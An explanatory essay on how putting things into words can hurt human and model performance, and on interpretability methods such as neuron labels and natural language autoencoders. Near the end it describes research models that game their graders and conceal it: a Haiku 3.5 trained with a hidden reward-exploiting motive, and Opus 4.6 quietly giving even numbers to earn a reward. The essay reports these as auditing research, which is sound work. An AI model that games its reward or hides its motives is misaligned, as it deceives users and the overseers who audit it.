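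Having the right words may protect experts from verbal overshadowing without being the reason they remember wine so well. In *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts*, 24 experts and 24 novices tried to remember wines and other smells, and half of them also named what they smelled. The experts were better at naming smells but had a better memory only for wines, and the researchers concluded that language didn't explain this advantage.

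### Golfers who described their putting

Flegal and Anderson tested whether describing a movement could do similar harm. They asked 80 golfers to practice a putt until they had made three in a row. For the next five minutes, half wrote down every detail they could remember of how they had made the putt, while the rest rated how pleasant various words were. Then everyone putted again until they had made another three in a row.

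Among the better golfers, those who had described their putting needed twice as many attempts as those who had rated words. Five minutes of writing had brought them down to the level of the weaker golfers. Describing their putting had no measurable effect on the weaker golfers, who if anything did slightly better.

The experiment included neither experts nor beginners, so it can't show that describing a skill harms experts and spares beginners. The weaker golfers had been playing for about six years. The better ones had played for almost nine and reported an average score of 42.5 over nine holes, which is respectable for an amateur but far from professional. The better golfers were more like the untrained wine drinkers, with plenty of skill and probably not much practice in talking about it.

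In the University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?*, Anderson suggested that golf professionals who have often talked about their technique "might be less susceptible" to the harm. But Anderson also warned that people who teach golf might be undoing their own talent. The experiment included no teaching professionals, so it can't show which is true of them.

A later experiment near Paris involved 80 adults who had never played golf. Half of them learned to putt from close range and made few mistakes. The others learned from further away and made many mistakes, which encourages people to form theories about what they are doing wrong. After 160 putts, half of each group spent three minutes writing about their putting, while the rest did word puzzles. Everyone then took 40 putts from a distance between those the two groups had practiced.

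Describing their putting seemed to hurt the people who had learned from further away. The researchers had thought it was most likely to hurt those who had learned from close range, because they should have had less of their skill in words. The new distance was easier for the people who had learned from further away. Among them, those who did puzzles made nearly six more putts than in their last practice round, while those who wrote about their putting made only two or three more. But the writers had been ahead before they wrote anything, so they finished less than two putts behind. The difference between the two kinds of learner was also too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of harm, but it does not support the common belief, written into the French school curriculum, that beginners should learn to put a sport into words.

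Flegal and Anderson offered two explanations for their result. The brain may have one system for facts and another for skills, and vigorous use of the first may temporarily suppress the second. If so, describing a putt should also harm other skills learned in the same session, much as describing one face can make people worse at recognizing another. Alternatively, the golfers may have kept paying attention to the parts of the movement they had just described.

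### Attention and automatic skill

The idea that attention can spoil a skill is older than the golf experiment. The psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr argue that beginners keep the steps of a skill in mind and work through them one at a time. With practice, the steps merge into a procedure that runs without much attention. If an expert then attends to the steps, the procedure breaks back into separate steps, which takes longer and leaves more room for error. Beilock and Carr also use this account to explain why athletes choke under pressure, since anxiety can make people watch what they are doing.

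In a 2002 experiment by Beilock, Carr and colleagues, experienced golfers putted worse while monitoring the exact moment the club finished its follow-through than while listening for a tone. Both tasks took up attention, so having a second task can't explain the difference. Novices, however, seemed to benefit from attending to their movements.

Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, is the best-known critic of the idea that experts should stop thinking and just do it. She argues that experts often attend to what they are doing, and that this needn't harm them and may help. One problem with the experiments is that they direct people's attention to things an expert would normally ignore. For example, a golfer who has to monitor the end of the follow-through, when the ball has already gone, may putt badly because the task is strange rather than because thinking about putting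 is harmful.

Skilled golfers seem to think a good deal while putting. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, golfers said their thoughts aloud as they putted. Both the more skilled and the less skilled reported more thoughts on harder putts, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they mentioned the mechanics of the movement. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a good putt is automatic. In another study, 12 professionals and 12 amateurs talked as they assessed and played putts of various lengths. The professionals talked more than the amateurs about planning where the ball should go and less about technique.

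Much of this disagreement could be about what experts attend to. A golfer may need to think hard about the slope but do best not to think about her wrists. The two studies of golfers' thoughts can't show whether this is right, because they recorded what golfers were thinking without making some of them think about something else. The follow-through experiment did control what golfers attended to, but it had them attend to something no golfer would choose.

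### Reasons for liking jam

People in the wine and golf experiments had to describe what they had tasted or done. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) studied what happens when people have to give reasons instead.

In a 1991 study, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated from good to bad. Before rating the jams themselves, some students wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The ratings of students who wrote about their majors had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.11 for students who analyzed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams.

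Wilson and Schooler also asked 243 students to choose among college courses. Analyzing reasons again moved people away from expert opinion, and so did evaluating every feature of every course. The researchers thought that analyzing reasons can draw attention to features that don't matter much, while evaluating everything can make the options look more alike than they are.

In the jam study, Timothy Wilson extended the argument he had made with Nisbett. If people name plausible reasons instead of the real ones, they may then believe those reasons and change their minds to match. Suppose a student enjoys a jam but can only think to say that it is lumpy. He may decide that he doesn't like it much. The lumpiness would then explain his rating, even though he liked the jam at first, so an experimenter who checked only the rating would conclude that he knew his own mind very well.

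The students' ratings agreed closely with the reasons they had written. In The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, Newell and Shanks take this as evidence that the students knew the immediate basis for their ratings, though they add that the students may just have wanted to look consistent. They also note that most of the students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have forgotten some of the tastes and written whatever was easy to put into words. Five students in an early version gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and they agreed better with the experts. Five is too few to draw a conclusion from, but it would be worth repeating this version with more people.

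A more basic objection is that disagreeing with experts about jam isn't a mistake, since a student may simply like cheap jam. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accepted that a change of attitude doesn't show that thinking about reasons is harmful, and looked for a better measure. They let students choose a poster to take home. Those who had analyzed their reasons tended to choose different posters from the others, and were less happy with their choice a few weeks later. In 1999 Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine used an even clearer standard, the results of basketball games, and found that fans who analyzed their reasons made worse predictions.

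These studies support the general idea, but they are small, and nobody seems to have repeated the jam study on the scale of the 31 laboratories that repeated the robbery video. A related, bolder claim has failed badly. Some psychologists argued that people make better complex decisions, such as which car to buy, if something distracts them from thinking about the decision at all. In an experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% picked the best option whether or not they had been free to think. This result counts against the idea that the unconscious is good at such decisions, but it doesn't refute the jam study, where the students who did better were mainly spared from justifying their decision rather than distracted from it.

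### Insight problems

Maier's two-cord puzzle is an insight problem, in which people typically get stuck and then see the answer all at once. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks reported in 1993 that people solved fewer insight problems if they had to think aloud while they worked, or stop partway through to describe their approach. Neither requirement did comparable harm on problems that people could solve by reasoning step by step.

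They suggested that insight depends on processes that people can't put into words, and that talking crowds these out. Melcher and Schooler favored a slightly different idea, that talking keeps people fixed on their first interpretation. Someone who keeps explaining how he might reach the second cord will find it harder to notice that the cord could swing to him.

Later work has not clearly confirmed the result. In 2010 Ken Gilhooly and colleagues compared people who thought aloud with people who worked in silence, on insight and ordinary problems, some spatial and some verbal. Thinking aloud impaired performance more on spatial problems than on verbal ones, but no more on insight problems than on ordinary ones. Perhaps the difficulty comes from translating pictures into words and has little to do with insight. FORRT's list of replication attempts for the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*,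 which published the 1993 paper, covers 57 studies but not that one. Such lists are incomplete, so the omission is only weak evidence that no one has tried a close replication.

### Speaking thoughts and explaining them

Some of these experiments asked people to say whatever they were thinking, and others asked for descriptions or reasons. Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that psychologists had been treating very different activities as the same.

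Ericsson and Simon sorted verbal reports into three levels by how much work lies between having a thought and saying it. At Level 1, people say aloud what is already in their minds as words. Someone multiplying 29 by 4 might mutter "four nines are thirty-six". At Level 2, they have to put a thought into words first, such as when it is a mental picture. At Level 3, they also have to do something else, such as pick out only certain kinds of thoughts, watch their own movements, or work out why they did something. A think-aloud report stays at the first two levels, because people speak their thoughts during a task without explaining them.

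Ericsson and Simon predicted that talking would change how people think only if the instructions called for information they wouldn't otherwise have attended to. Putting thoughts into words might slow people down, but they should still follow the same steps and reach the same answer.

Ericsson and Simon also used this to answer Nisbett and Wilson. They argued that people give inaccurate reports when a researcher asks about something they never attended to, because they have to infer an answer instead of remembering one. They didn't claim that every other report is true. If someone says that she solved a problem by breaking it into smaller goals, she may only be saying what sounds sensible. But if she immediately names the goals, and they fit the other evidence of how she solved it, her answer is much harder to explain unless she remembers them. Ericsson and Simon also expected practice to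 leave fewer intermediate steps in attention, which may be part of why experts omit so much.

In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested the prediction by combining 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked during a task with people who did it in silence. Plain thinking aloud made people slower, but its average effect on accuracy was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero and on the same scale as the 0.12 that Meissner and Brigham found for faces. Describing or explaining did change performance and, unlike in the wine and golf studies, improved it on average. Having to justify each move in a puzzle may help people catch mistakes, while tasting a wine may not involve any mistakes to catch.

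Thinking aloud can harm performance on some tasks even if its average effect across tasks is zero. Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, asked 60 students to interpret six line graphs, such as one showing how crop yield depended on nitrogen and planting density. Students who studied each graph in silence and then explained it got more of them right than those who thought aloud throughout. Students who thought aloud alone in the room also tended to do worse than the silent group, as did those who thought aloud and then gave a summary, so neither an audience nor the lack of a final summary seems to explain the result. But each group had only 15 students, and the researchers judged understanding from what people said, which meant the silent students could discard a bad idea before anyone heard it.

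The distinction between speaking and explaining accounts for the jam study best. Students who might otherwise have only noticed how much they liked a jam had to produce reasons, which is Level 3. The distinction may also account for the golfers. Better golfers probably attend to fewer of their movements, so they would have had to reconstruct more to fill five minutes with detail, while weaker golfers could report what they had already been thinking about.

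Wine and face descriptions are harder to assign to a level. Putting a taste into words seems to be Level 2, which should be harmless, but Melcher and Schooler asked for a description that would let somebody else identify the wine, and Ericsson and Simon had noted that describing something for another person takes extra work. Ericsson (2002) discussed verbal overshadowing in these terms, contrasting it with procedures that let people express their thoughts freely. The 94 studies can't confirm this explanation, because their participants talked during a task, while people in the wine and face experiments wrote their descriptions afterwards, from memory, and then took another test.

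The kind of report also cannot explain why the wine drinkers differed from one another. All the describers had the same instructions and the same four minutes, but only the untrained drinkers did worse. If the result is right, the harm depends on who is describing as well as on what they are asked to report. The obvious next experiment is to teach the vocabulary to some untrained drinkers but not others, then ask both groups to describe a wine before they try to recognize it.

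## Language models on tasks where words hinder people

The wine and golf experiments had to compare different people, because a person's first taste of a wine can't be repeated. A language model can attempt the same problem twice with no memory of the first attempt, once answering immediately and once writing a chain of thought first. To find out where chain of thought does harm, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* on six kinds of task where psychologists had found that talking or deliberating makes people perform worse. Chain of thought clearly reduced the models' performance on three of them.

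### Letter strings from a hidden grammar

In artificial grammar learning, people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow them too. The rules work like a map of one-way streets, each marked with a letter, and a string follows the rules if some route from the entrance to the exit spells it. People can make these judgments without being able to say how, so the task is a small laboratory example of tacit knowledge. In a 1993 experiment by Fallshore and Schooler, people who had to put their thinking into words did worse.

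Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars. For each one, they gave a model 15 strings that fitted and asked whether each of 44 new strings did too, for 4,400 problems in total. Half of the new strings fitted and the other half had one wrong letter, so guessing would score 50%.

One set of examples included DGBDC, DGQQUC and FDMQUQC, and the new string, DGBDQC, fits their pattern. When told to reason first, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote that all the examples had seven letters and rejected the new string because it had six, but nine of the 15 examples had fewer than seven.

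Across all 4,400 problems, GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Six other models also did worse with reasoning, three of them by only about 2 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with reasoning (67.7%) than without it (65.9%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The paper's headline figure is a larger drop of 36.3 points, but this compares two models that may differ in important ways besides reasoning. GPT-4o answered 94.0% of a smaller set of 440 problems correctly without reasoning, while o1-preview got 57.7%. OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason before answering, and the researchers couldn't turn this off. GPT-4o alone fell from 94.0% to 62.5% on the same problems with reasoning, so most of the gap remains when the model is the same. But those problems came from only ten grammars, on which GPT-4o did unusually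 well when answering directly, so the 23-point drop on the full set is a better estimate.

Part of the problem may be that the grammars were too complicated to put into words, but the rule about seven letters was easy to put into words and false. A model that reasons badly about letter strings can lose accuracy even if language is adequate for the task. When the researchers told GPT-4o to look at which letters follow which, a sensible strategy for these grammars, it scored 68.4% on the smaller set. That was a little better than with ordinary reasoning but still far below 94.0%. A hint about what to look for wasn't enough, though GPT-4o may also have followed it badly.

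### Faces and vehicles

For the face task, Liu and colleagues used an image generator to make 500 problems. In each problem, a model saw one face and had to find the same person among five others. All the faces in a problem fitted the same description of race, gender, age group, eye color and hair. All six vision models (models that take images as well as text) scored lower when they reasoned before answering. Two of them scored below the 20% expected from guessing, often because they answered that all the pictures showed the same person, and the drop for one of those two could easily be chance. The results for the other four are more informative: Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 3 points, and the rest lost between 11 and 14.

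This looks like verbal overshadowing, but words can't have distorted a memory here, because there was no delay and the first face was still in the model's input while it answered.

Nor does the trouble seem to be that words can't distinguish similar faces. In a further test of 100 problems, the five faces had different descriptions, so that hair color alone might sometimes have identified the right one. If a lack of words were the problem, reasoning should have done less harm here. Instead GPT-4o fell from 61% to 32%, more than twice the drop on the lookalikes. (It's odd that GPT-4o did no better on these supposedly easier problems even when it answered directly, so it would be unwise to lean on this test too heavily.)

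A more likely cause is that models misread the picture and then reason from their mistakes. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports that when vision models reasoned to a wrong answer, over half of the errors were misread visual details. Showing the model the image again at intervals partly helped. This suggests that a model may rely less on the picture as its text gets longer, somewhat as a witness who can't look at a robber again may come to rely on her description of him.

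The third task was to learn categories with exceptions. A model saw ten vehicles one at a time, guessed whether each was in Class A or Class B, and then was told the answer. It went through the list up to 15 times, stopping once it got all ten right. One feature, such as whether the vehicle drove on glaciers or in jungles, indicated the right class 80% of the time. Every vehicle also had its own license plate, so after the first pass a model could get everything right by finding each plate earlier in the conversation and copying the answer.

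GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to learn the categories when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it got stuck at about eight of the ten vehicles correct, the score it would get by following the climate rule and ignoring the exceptions. People who have to explain such categories also learn them more slowly, apparently because they too look for a general rule.

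Difficulty putting the rule into words is a poor explanation for this result, since "check the license plate" is easy to say. When the researchers told GPT-4o to do that and ignore the other features, it got every vehicle right on the second pass in all 15 trials, with or without reasoning. In another version, they replaced the plates with a code of 0 or 1 that always matched the class, which is also an easy rule to state. GPT-4o usually needed about two passes to get all ten vehicles right when answering directly, but with reasoning it failed to do so within seven passes in 29 of 30 trials.

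These are the results for the four best-known models, with direct answers first and reasoned answers second:

| Model | Letter strings correct | Faces correct | Passes needed to learn the vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% / 64.4% | 64.0% / 51.2% | 2.9 / 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% / 62.7% | 44.0% / 29.6% | 2.4 / 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% / 67.7% | 97.8% / 94.8% | 2.3 / 6.4 |
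| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% / 62.0% | 66.0% / 54.6% | Not tested |

### Where the human pattern did not carry over

On the other three tasks, reasoning had mixed effects or none. In one, people get worse at noticing that two statements contradict each other if they first explain how both could be true. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on one set of statements from 53% to 94%, but Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro got slightly worse. Liu and colleagues point out that the people in the original study had no expertise in logic, whereas models' training data includes a great deal of logic.

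Another task is to judge how full a glass must be for its water to reach the rim at the same angle of tilt as the water in a different glass. People do better if they imagine tilting the glasses than if they reason in words. The models did about equally badly with or without reasoning in words, getting between 31% and 42% right where guessing would give 25%. The researchers think this is because models have no experience of movement to draw on, so reasoning in words didn't replace a better method.

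The last task was to choose the best of four apartments from a long list of their features. Reasoning mostly helped, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 81% to 95% on the easiest choices, but Llama 3.1 70B did far worse with reasoning because it often failed to give an answer. The researchers suggest that people couldn't keep all the features in mind, while the models could reread them. But the task comes from research claiming that people make better complex decisions when distracted. That claim has held up badly, so the human effect the researchers are trying to explain may not be real.

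These explanations are reasonable but rather flexible. If reasoning had hurt the models on the water task, one could easily have said that the models, like people, were using words for a task poorly suited to words. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the changes they made to adapt the tasks for models could also explain the mismatches.

They do have evidence that psychology is a good place to look for tasks on which reasoning hurts models. They compared their 50 results with 378 from earlier research, and none of 100,000 random samples of 50 earlier results had as large an average drop in performance. But their 50 results came from only six tasks, and several models failing on the same task is much weaker evidence than failures on several tasks. The comparison also can't show that people and models fail for the same reason.

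### Whether newer models do worse with reasoning

All the models in the table date from 2024, and models have improved enormously since then. The best later evidence concerns fine visual discrimination.

Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, asked five fairly small open models to identify the exact type of aircraft, flower, car or pet in a photograph. Reasoning lowered every model's average accuracy by 2 to 6 points. But all five did better on pets with reasoning, three of them by about 10 points. It isn't obvious why, since there are plenty of words for petals as well as for a dog's ears and coat.

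They then trained one small model to produce reasoning of different lengths, and its accuracy fell as the reasoning got longer. This is better evidence than a correlation, which might arise only because models write more about harder photographs. However, even the longest reasoning was only 60 to 80 characters, about a dozen words, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that reason for pages. Long reasoning can also reduce accuracy on tasks that don't involve perception. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

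A more recent test, *PURE* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found mostly benefits. It asked models whether online listings showed the same product, along with questions about the skills this requires. The researchers ran six models with "thinking" (built-in reasoning before the answer) switched off and then on, so each model was compared with itself. Thinking raised overall scores by 5 to 14 points. On questions about spotting visual differences between products, all six models improved by 11 to 31 points.

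The task closest to face matching was to judge whether two pictures showed the same version of a product, despite changes in how the seller had photographed it. Thinking helped three models slightly, hurt two slightly and made no difference to one. It may still hurt recognition of fine details in a single picture. Three models got 4 to 5 points worse at this, including the strongest of the six, Qwen3.8-Max, which fell from 87% to 82%. But each of these losses comes to only four or five questions, two other models didn't change, and one improved by 18 points. Results for products may not apply to faces, and nobody seems to have repeated the face task itself with the reasoning models of 2026.

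If words limit models on such tasks, the models should do better when they can reason in some other form. *Chain-of-Visual-Thought* (2025) describes models trained to include visual information, compressed into numbers, in their reasoning. They did better than strong ordinary models on tasks that depend on fine detail. This fits the idea that words lose detail that numbers can keep, but the training alone may have improved the models' perception.

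There is less evidence on hidden grammars. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) tested models including o3-mini and GPT-5 on very simple random grammars. Whether they answered directly or reasoned step by step, the models did worse than a program that only looks up what followed the last few symbols when they appeared earlier. Step-by-step reasoning therefore can't be the only cause of models' trouble with unfamiliar grammars, but this doesn't settle whether it makes them worse.

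*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) tested a wider range of formal languages. The reasoning model o3 did best, though its average accuracy was only 28%. Crediting its lead to reasoning would repeat the mistake behind the 36-point headline, because o3 also differs from the other models in other ways.

### A prediction about social bias

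If reasoning disrupts what models pick up from statistical patterns, it might also weaken their stereotypes. Some psychologists think people acquire implicit biases by absorbing which things tend to occur together, much as they absorb an artificial grammar. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) used this idea to predict that models would show less bias when they reasoned before answering.

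They tested 15 stereotypes by having models pair words. In the test of gender and careers, for example, a model had to attach either "Ben" or "Julia" to each of a list of words about work and family. The score was

bias = (share of work words given to Ben) + (share of family words given to Julia) − 1

so a model that gave Ben six of seven work words and Julia five of seven family words would score 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.57. A score of 0 means no bias.

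Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 with reasoning switched on. OpenAI's score fell from 0.41 with GPT-4.1 to 0.13 with o3, but this was again a comparison between two different models. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B barely changed.

That partly supports the prediction, but Apsel and Jones then ran a better test of the idea behind it. Some neutral words tend to appear with negative or positive ones. "Cause", for example, often appears with damage and illness, and "restore" with peace and health. Models make these associations too, and if reasoning generally weakened learned associations, it should have weakened these as well. Reasoning had no significant effect on them in any of the models, and the scores for Claude and OpenAI's models rose slightly.

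Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning instead helps some models apply what their developers taught them about fairness, which would explain why only the social biases fell. They couldn't confirm this, because they didn't analyze the reasoning text and had no access to the inner workings of the commercial models. The original analogy was also loose. A model works out an artificial grammar from 15 strings that it can consult, whereas it learned its stereotypes during training, from a vast amount of text that is no longer available to it.

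## Written descriptions of neurons and activations

Apsel and Jones couldn't look inside the commercial models to find out why reasoning reduced some social biases. Even with access, they would have seen long lists of unlabeled numbers. To make such numbers understandable, researchers have used other language models to describe neurons and activations in English. These descriptions are as easy to read as a person's account of their own judgment, and much easier to test.

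### How one model labels another's neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what made each neuron fire, based on passages that showed how strongly it had fired on each token. A simulator, also GPT-4, then used the description, but not the real activations, to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect match scored 1.

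A wrong label can score well. Suppose a neuron fires on any four-digit number, but nearly all the four-digit numbers in GPT-4's input are years, so GPT-4 labels the neuron "years". The simulator then predicts an activation of 10 for every year and 0 for everything else.

| Token | Real activation | Prediction from "years" |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 10 | 10 |
| 2003 | 9 | 10 |
| 1940 | 8 | 10 |
| pizza | 0 | 0 |
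| garden | 0 | 0 |
| quickly | 0 | 0 |

If a is the real activation, p is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²] = 135 ÷ √(123.5 × 150) ≈ 0.99

Adding a bank PIN (7391), an altitude in meters (8450) and a flight number (6620) lowers the score over the nine tokens to 0.49, because the neuron fires at 9, 10 and 8 while the simulator predicts 0 for all three. The label was just as wrong before, but the first six tokens included no four-digit numbers other than years.

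Most of the real labels scored poorly even on the original test. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but that the "vast majority" scored poorly. A later count found about 1,700 high scorers, still only 0.6% of the neurons. OpenAI also warned that the labels only describe when a neuron fires. A neuron that fires on periods could be preparing the model to write a capital letter or counting sentences, and the label "periods" would fit both equally well.

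### Testing the labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) looked for counterexamples to 300 of the 1,700 best labels. For each label, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted it, and put these into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for other tokens that made the neuron fire.

On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the things their labels covered (precision), and the labels covered 50% of the things that made the neurons fire (recall). The invented "years" label would have had 100% precision but 50% recall, since it covered only three of the six numbers. One real neuron, labeled "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

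The original scores did not reveal such errors because they were based on only ten passages per neuron, five in which the neuron fired most strongly and five chosen at random. If a label wrongly covers something rare, ten passages will probably not include it. Some labels were also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of labels contained the phrase "related to", and it's hard to decide, for example, whether cheese counts as a food item related to pizza.

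Huang and colleagues then ran an intervention test. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and overwrote some of its neurons with the values they had when the prompt was about the year 2000. If those neurons encode the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, overwriting neurons chosen by their labels worked about as well as overwriting neurons chosen at random. Choosing neurons by labels about numbers worked better than chance, but still much worse than choosing them directly by how they responded to the relevant words.

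The labels don't fully explain this result. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer, and even in the first layer of the network it took hundreds. A perfectly accurate label for one neuron might therefore fail the test because the neuron has so little effect by itself. The direct method also had the advantage of choosing neurons by their responses to the test prompts. Still, using the labels to decide which part of the model to edit would usually have worked no better than picking neurons at random.

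### Labels in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since trained models specifically to write and simulate such labels. The bigger change is that much of the work now labels features, which are patterns of activity spread across many neurons. A network called a sparse autoencoder finds features by learning to rebuild each activation from a small number of reusable patterns. It doesn't label them, so a person or a model still has to look at what activates each one and describe it. That description can be wrong in the same way as "years".

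Intervention tests have given much better results with features than with neurons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature labeled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

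The experiment is good evidence about what the Texas feature does, because it could easily have shown the label to be wrong. One weakness is that the features came from a second network trained to imitate Haiku, although the researchers measured the effect on Haiku itself. The bigger problem is that tracing features this way takes a lot of human work for each prompt, and a large model has millions of features.

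### Turning an activation into English and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes a whole activation at once. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation where a word would normally enter the network and generates four or five short passages describing it. The reconstructor takes only those passages as input and produces an estimate of the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match and adjusts the reconstructor to make its estimates more accurate.

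This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to say what a model reading a text must be "thinking about" when the text stopped. In later training they also penalized the verbalizer for departing from the way it wrote at the start.

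They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared distance from activation to reconstruction) ÷ (average squared distance from activation to mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the mean gives an average error of 10 and the NLA gives an error of 3, the NLA explains 0.7 of the variance. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored between 0.3 and 0.4 after training on the summaries alone, and later reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

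Some descriptions have been useful. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and in one case before anything in the prompt hinted at it. The team suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language.

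Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model exploited known flaws in the system that graded its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and hid that it was doing so. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of these flaws. AI agents questioned the model to try to find the motive behind its odd behavior. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when they had an NLA. Without one, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

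That is a real improvement, though the agents with NLAs still failed at least 85% of the time. The answer may also have come partly from the verbalizer's own memory, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the rigged model and so had learned about the invented study too. An auditor might not mind, since the secret is revealed either way, but this possibility weakens the result as evidence that the NLA was reading the activation.

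### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Editing the descriptions provides the best evidence that they capture something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times.

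The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited versions into two activations, and the researchers subtracted the first from the second to get a difference, Δ. They then pushed the model's real activation, h, in that direction:

new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

Here ‖h‖ is the overall size of the activation and α is the strength of the push. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were strange, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

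Adding something mouse-like to an activation might make a model write "mouse" whether or not it had been planning to write "rabbit". A second experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded, and pushed the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A push in a random direction had less effect. This result is harder to explain as the model repeating a word from the edited text, because "penalty" isn't an odd number. However, the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it on the public version of the model.

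A stricter test with the couplet entirely replaced the activation at the line break with one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse", with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. So an NLA may work much better when researchers already know where in the network to look.

### Invented details

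Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warned that NLAs often confabulate. One description of the carrot couplet quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which weren't in the prompt. They advised reading for general themes, putting more trust in claims that recur across several tokens, and checking anything important by another method. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reported that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of its claims about people or other named things and 24% about details.

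NLAs for smaller models are worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four that Anthropic had released, and in each one the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. For instance, when a text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, an NLA that the researchers had trained themselves called him Kristopher Ellis and then offered two other names. (A claim the text doesn't support could still be true of the model, such as a claim about which word it expects next. That doesn't excuse Kristopher Ellis.)

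Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. In three open models that Lek and colleagues retrained, unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved, but the descriptions also became more useful to a reader who had to answer questions about the text without seeing it.

A false claim can still be informative. If a text is about a Korean dynasty and the description names a king from that dynasty who doesn't appear in the text, the reconstructor can still use the name to infer the dynasty, so the verbalizer earns a reward for it.

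Rewarding accuracy directly seems to help if researchers do it late in training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a judge reward true claims and penalize false ones during a short final phase of training, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the verbalizer mostly learned to be vague.

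### Identifying a state without explaining it

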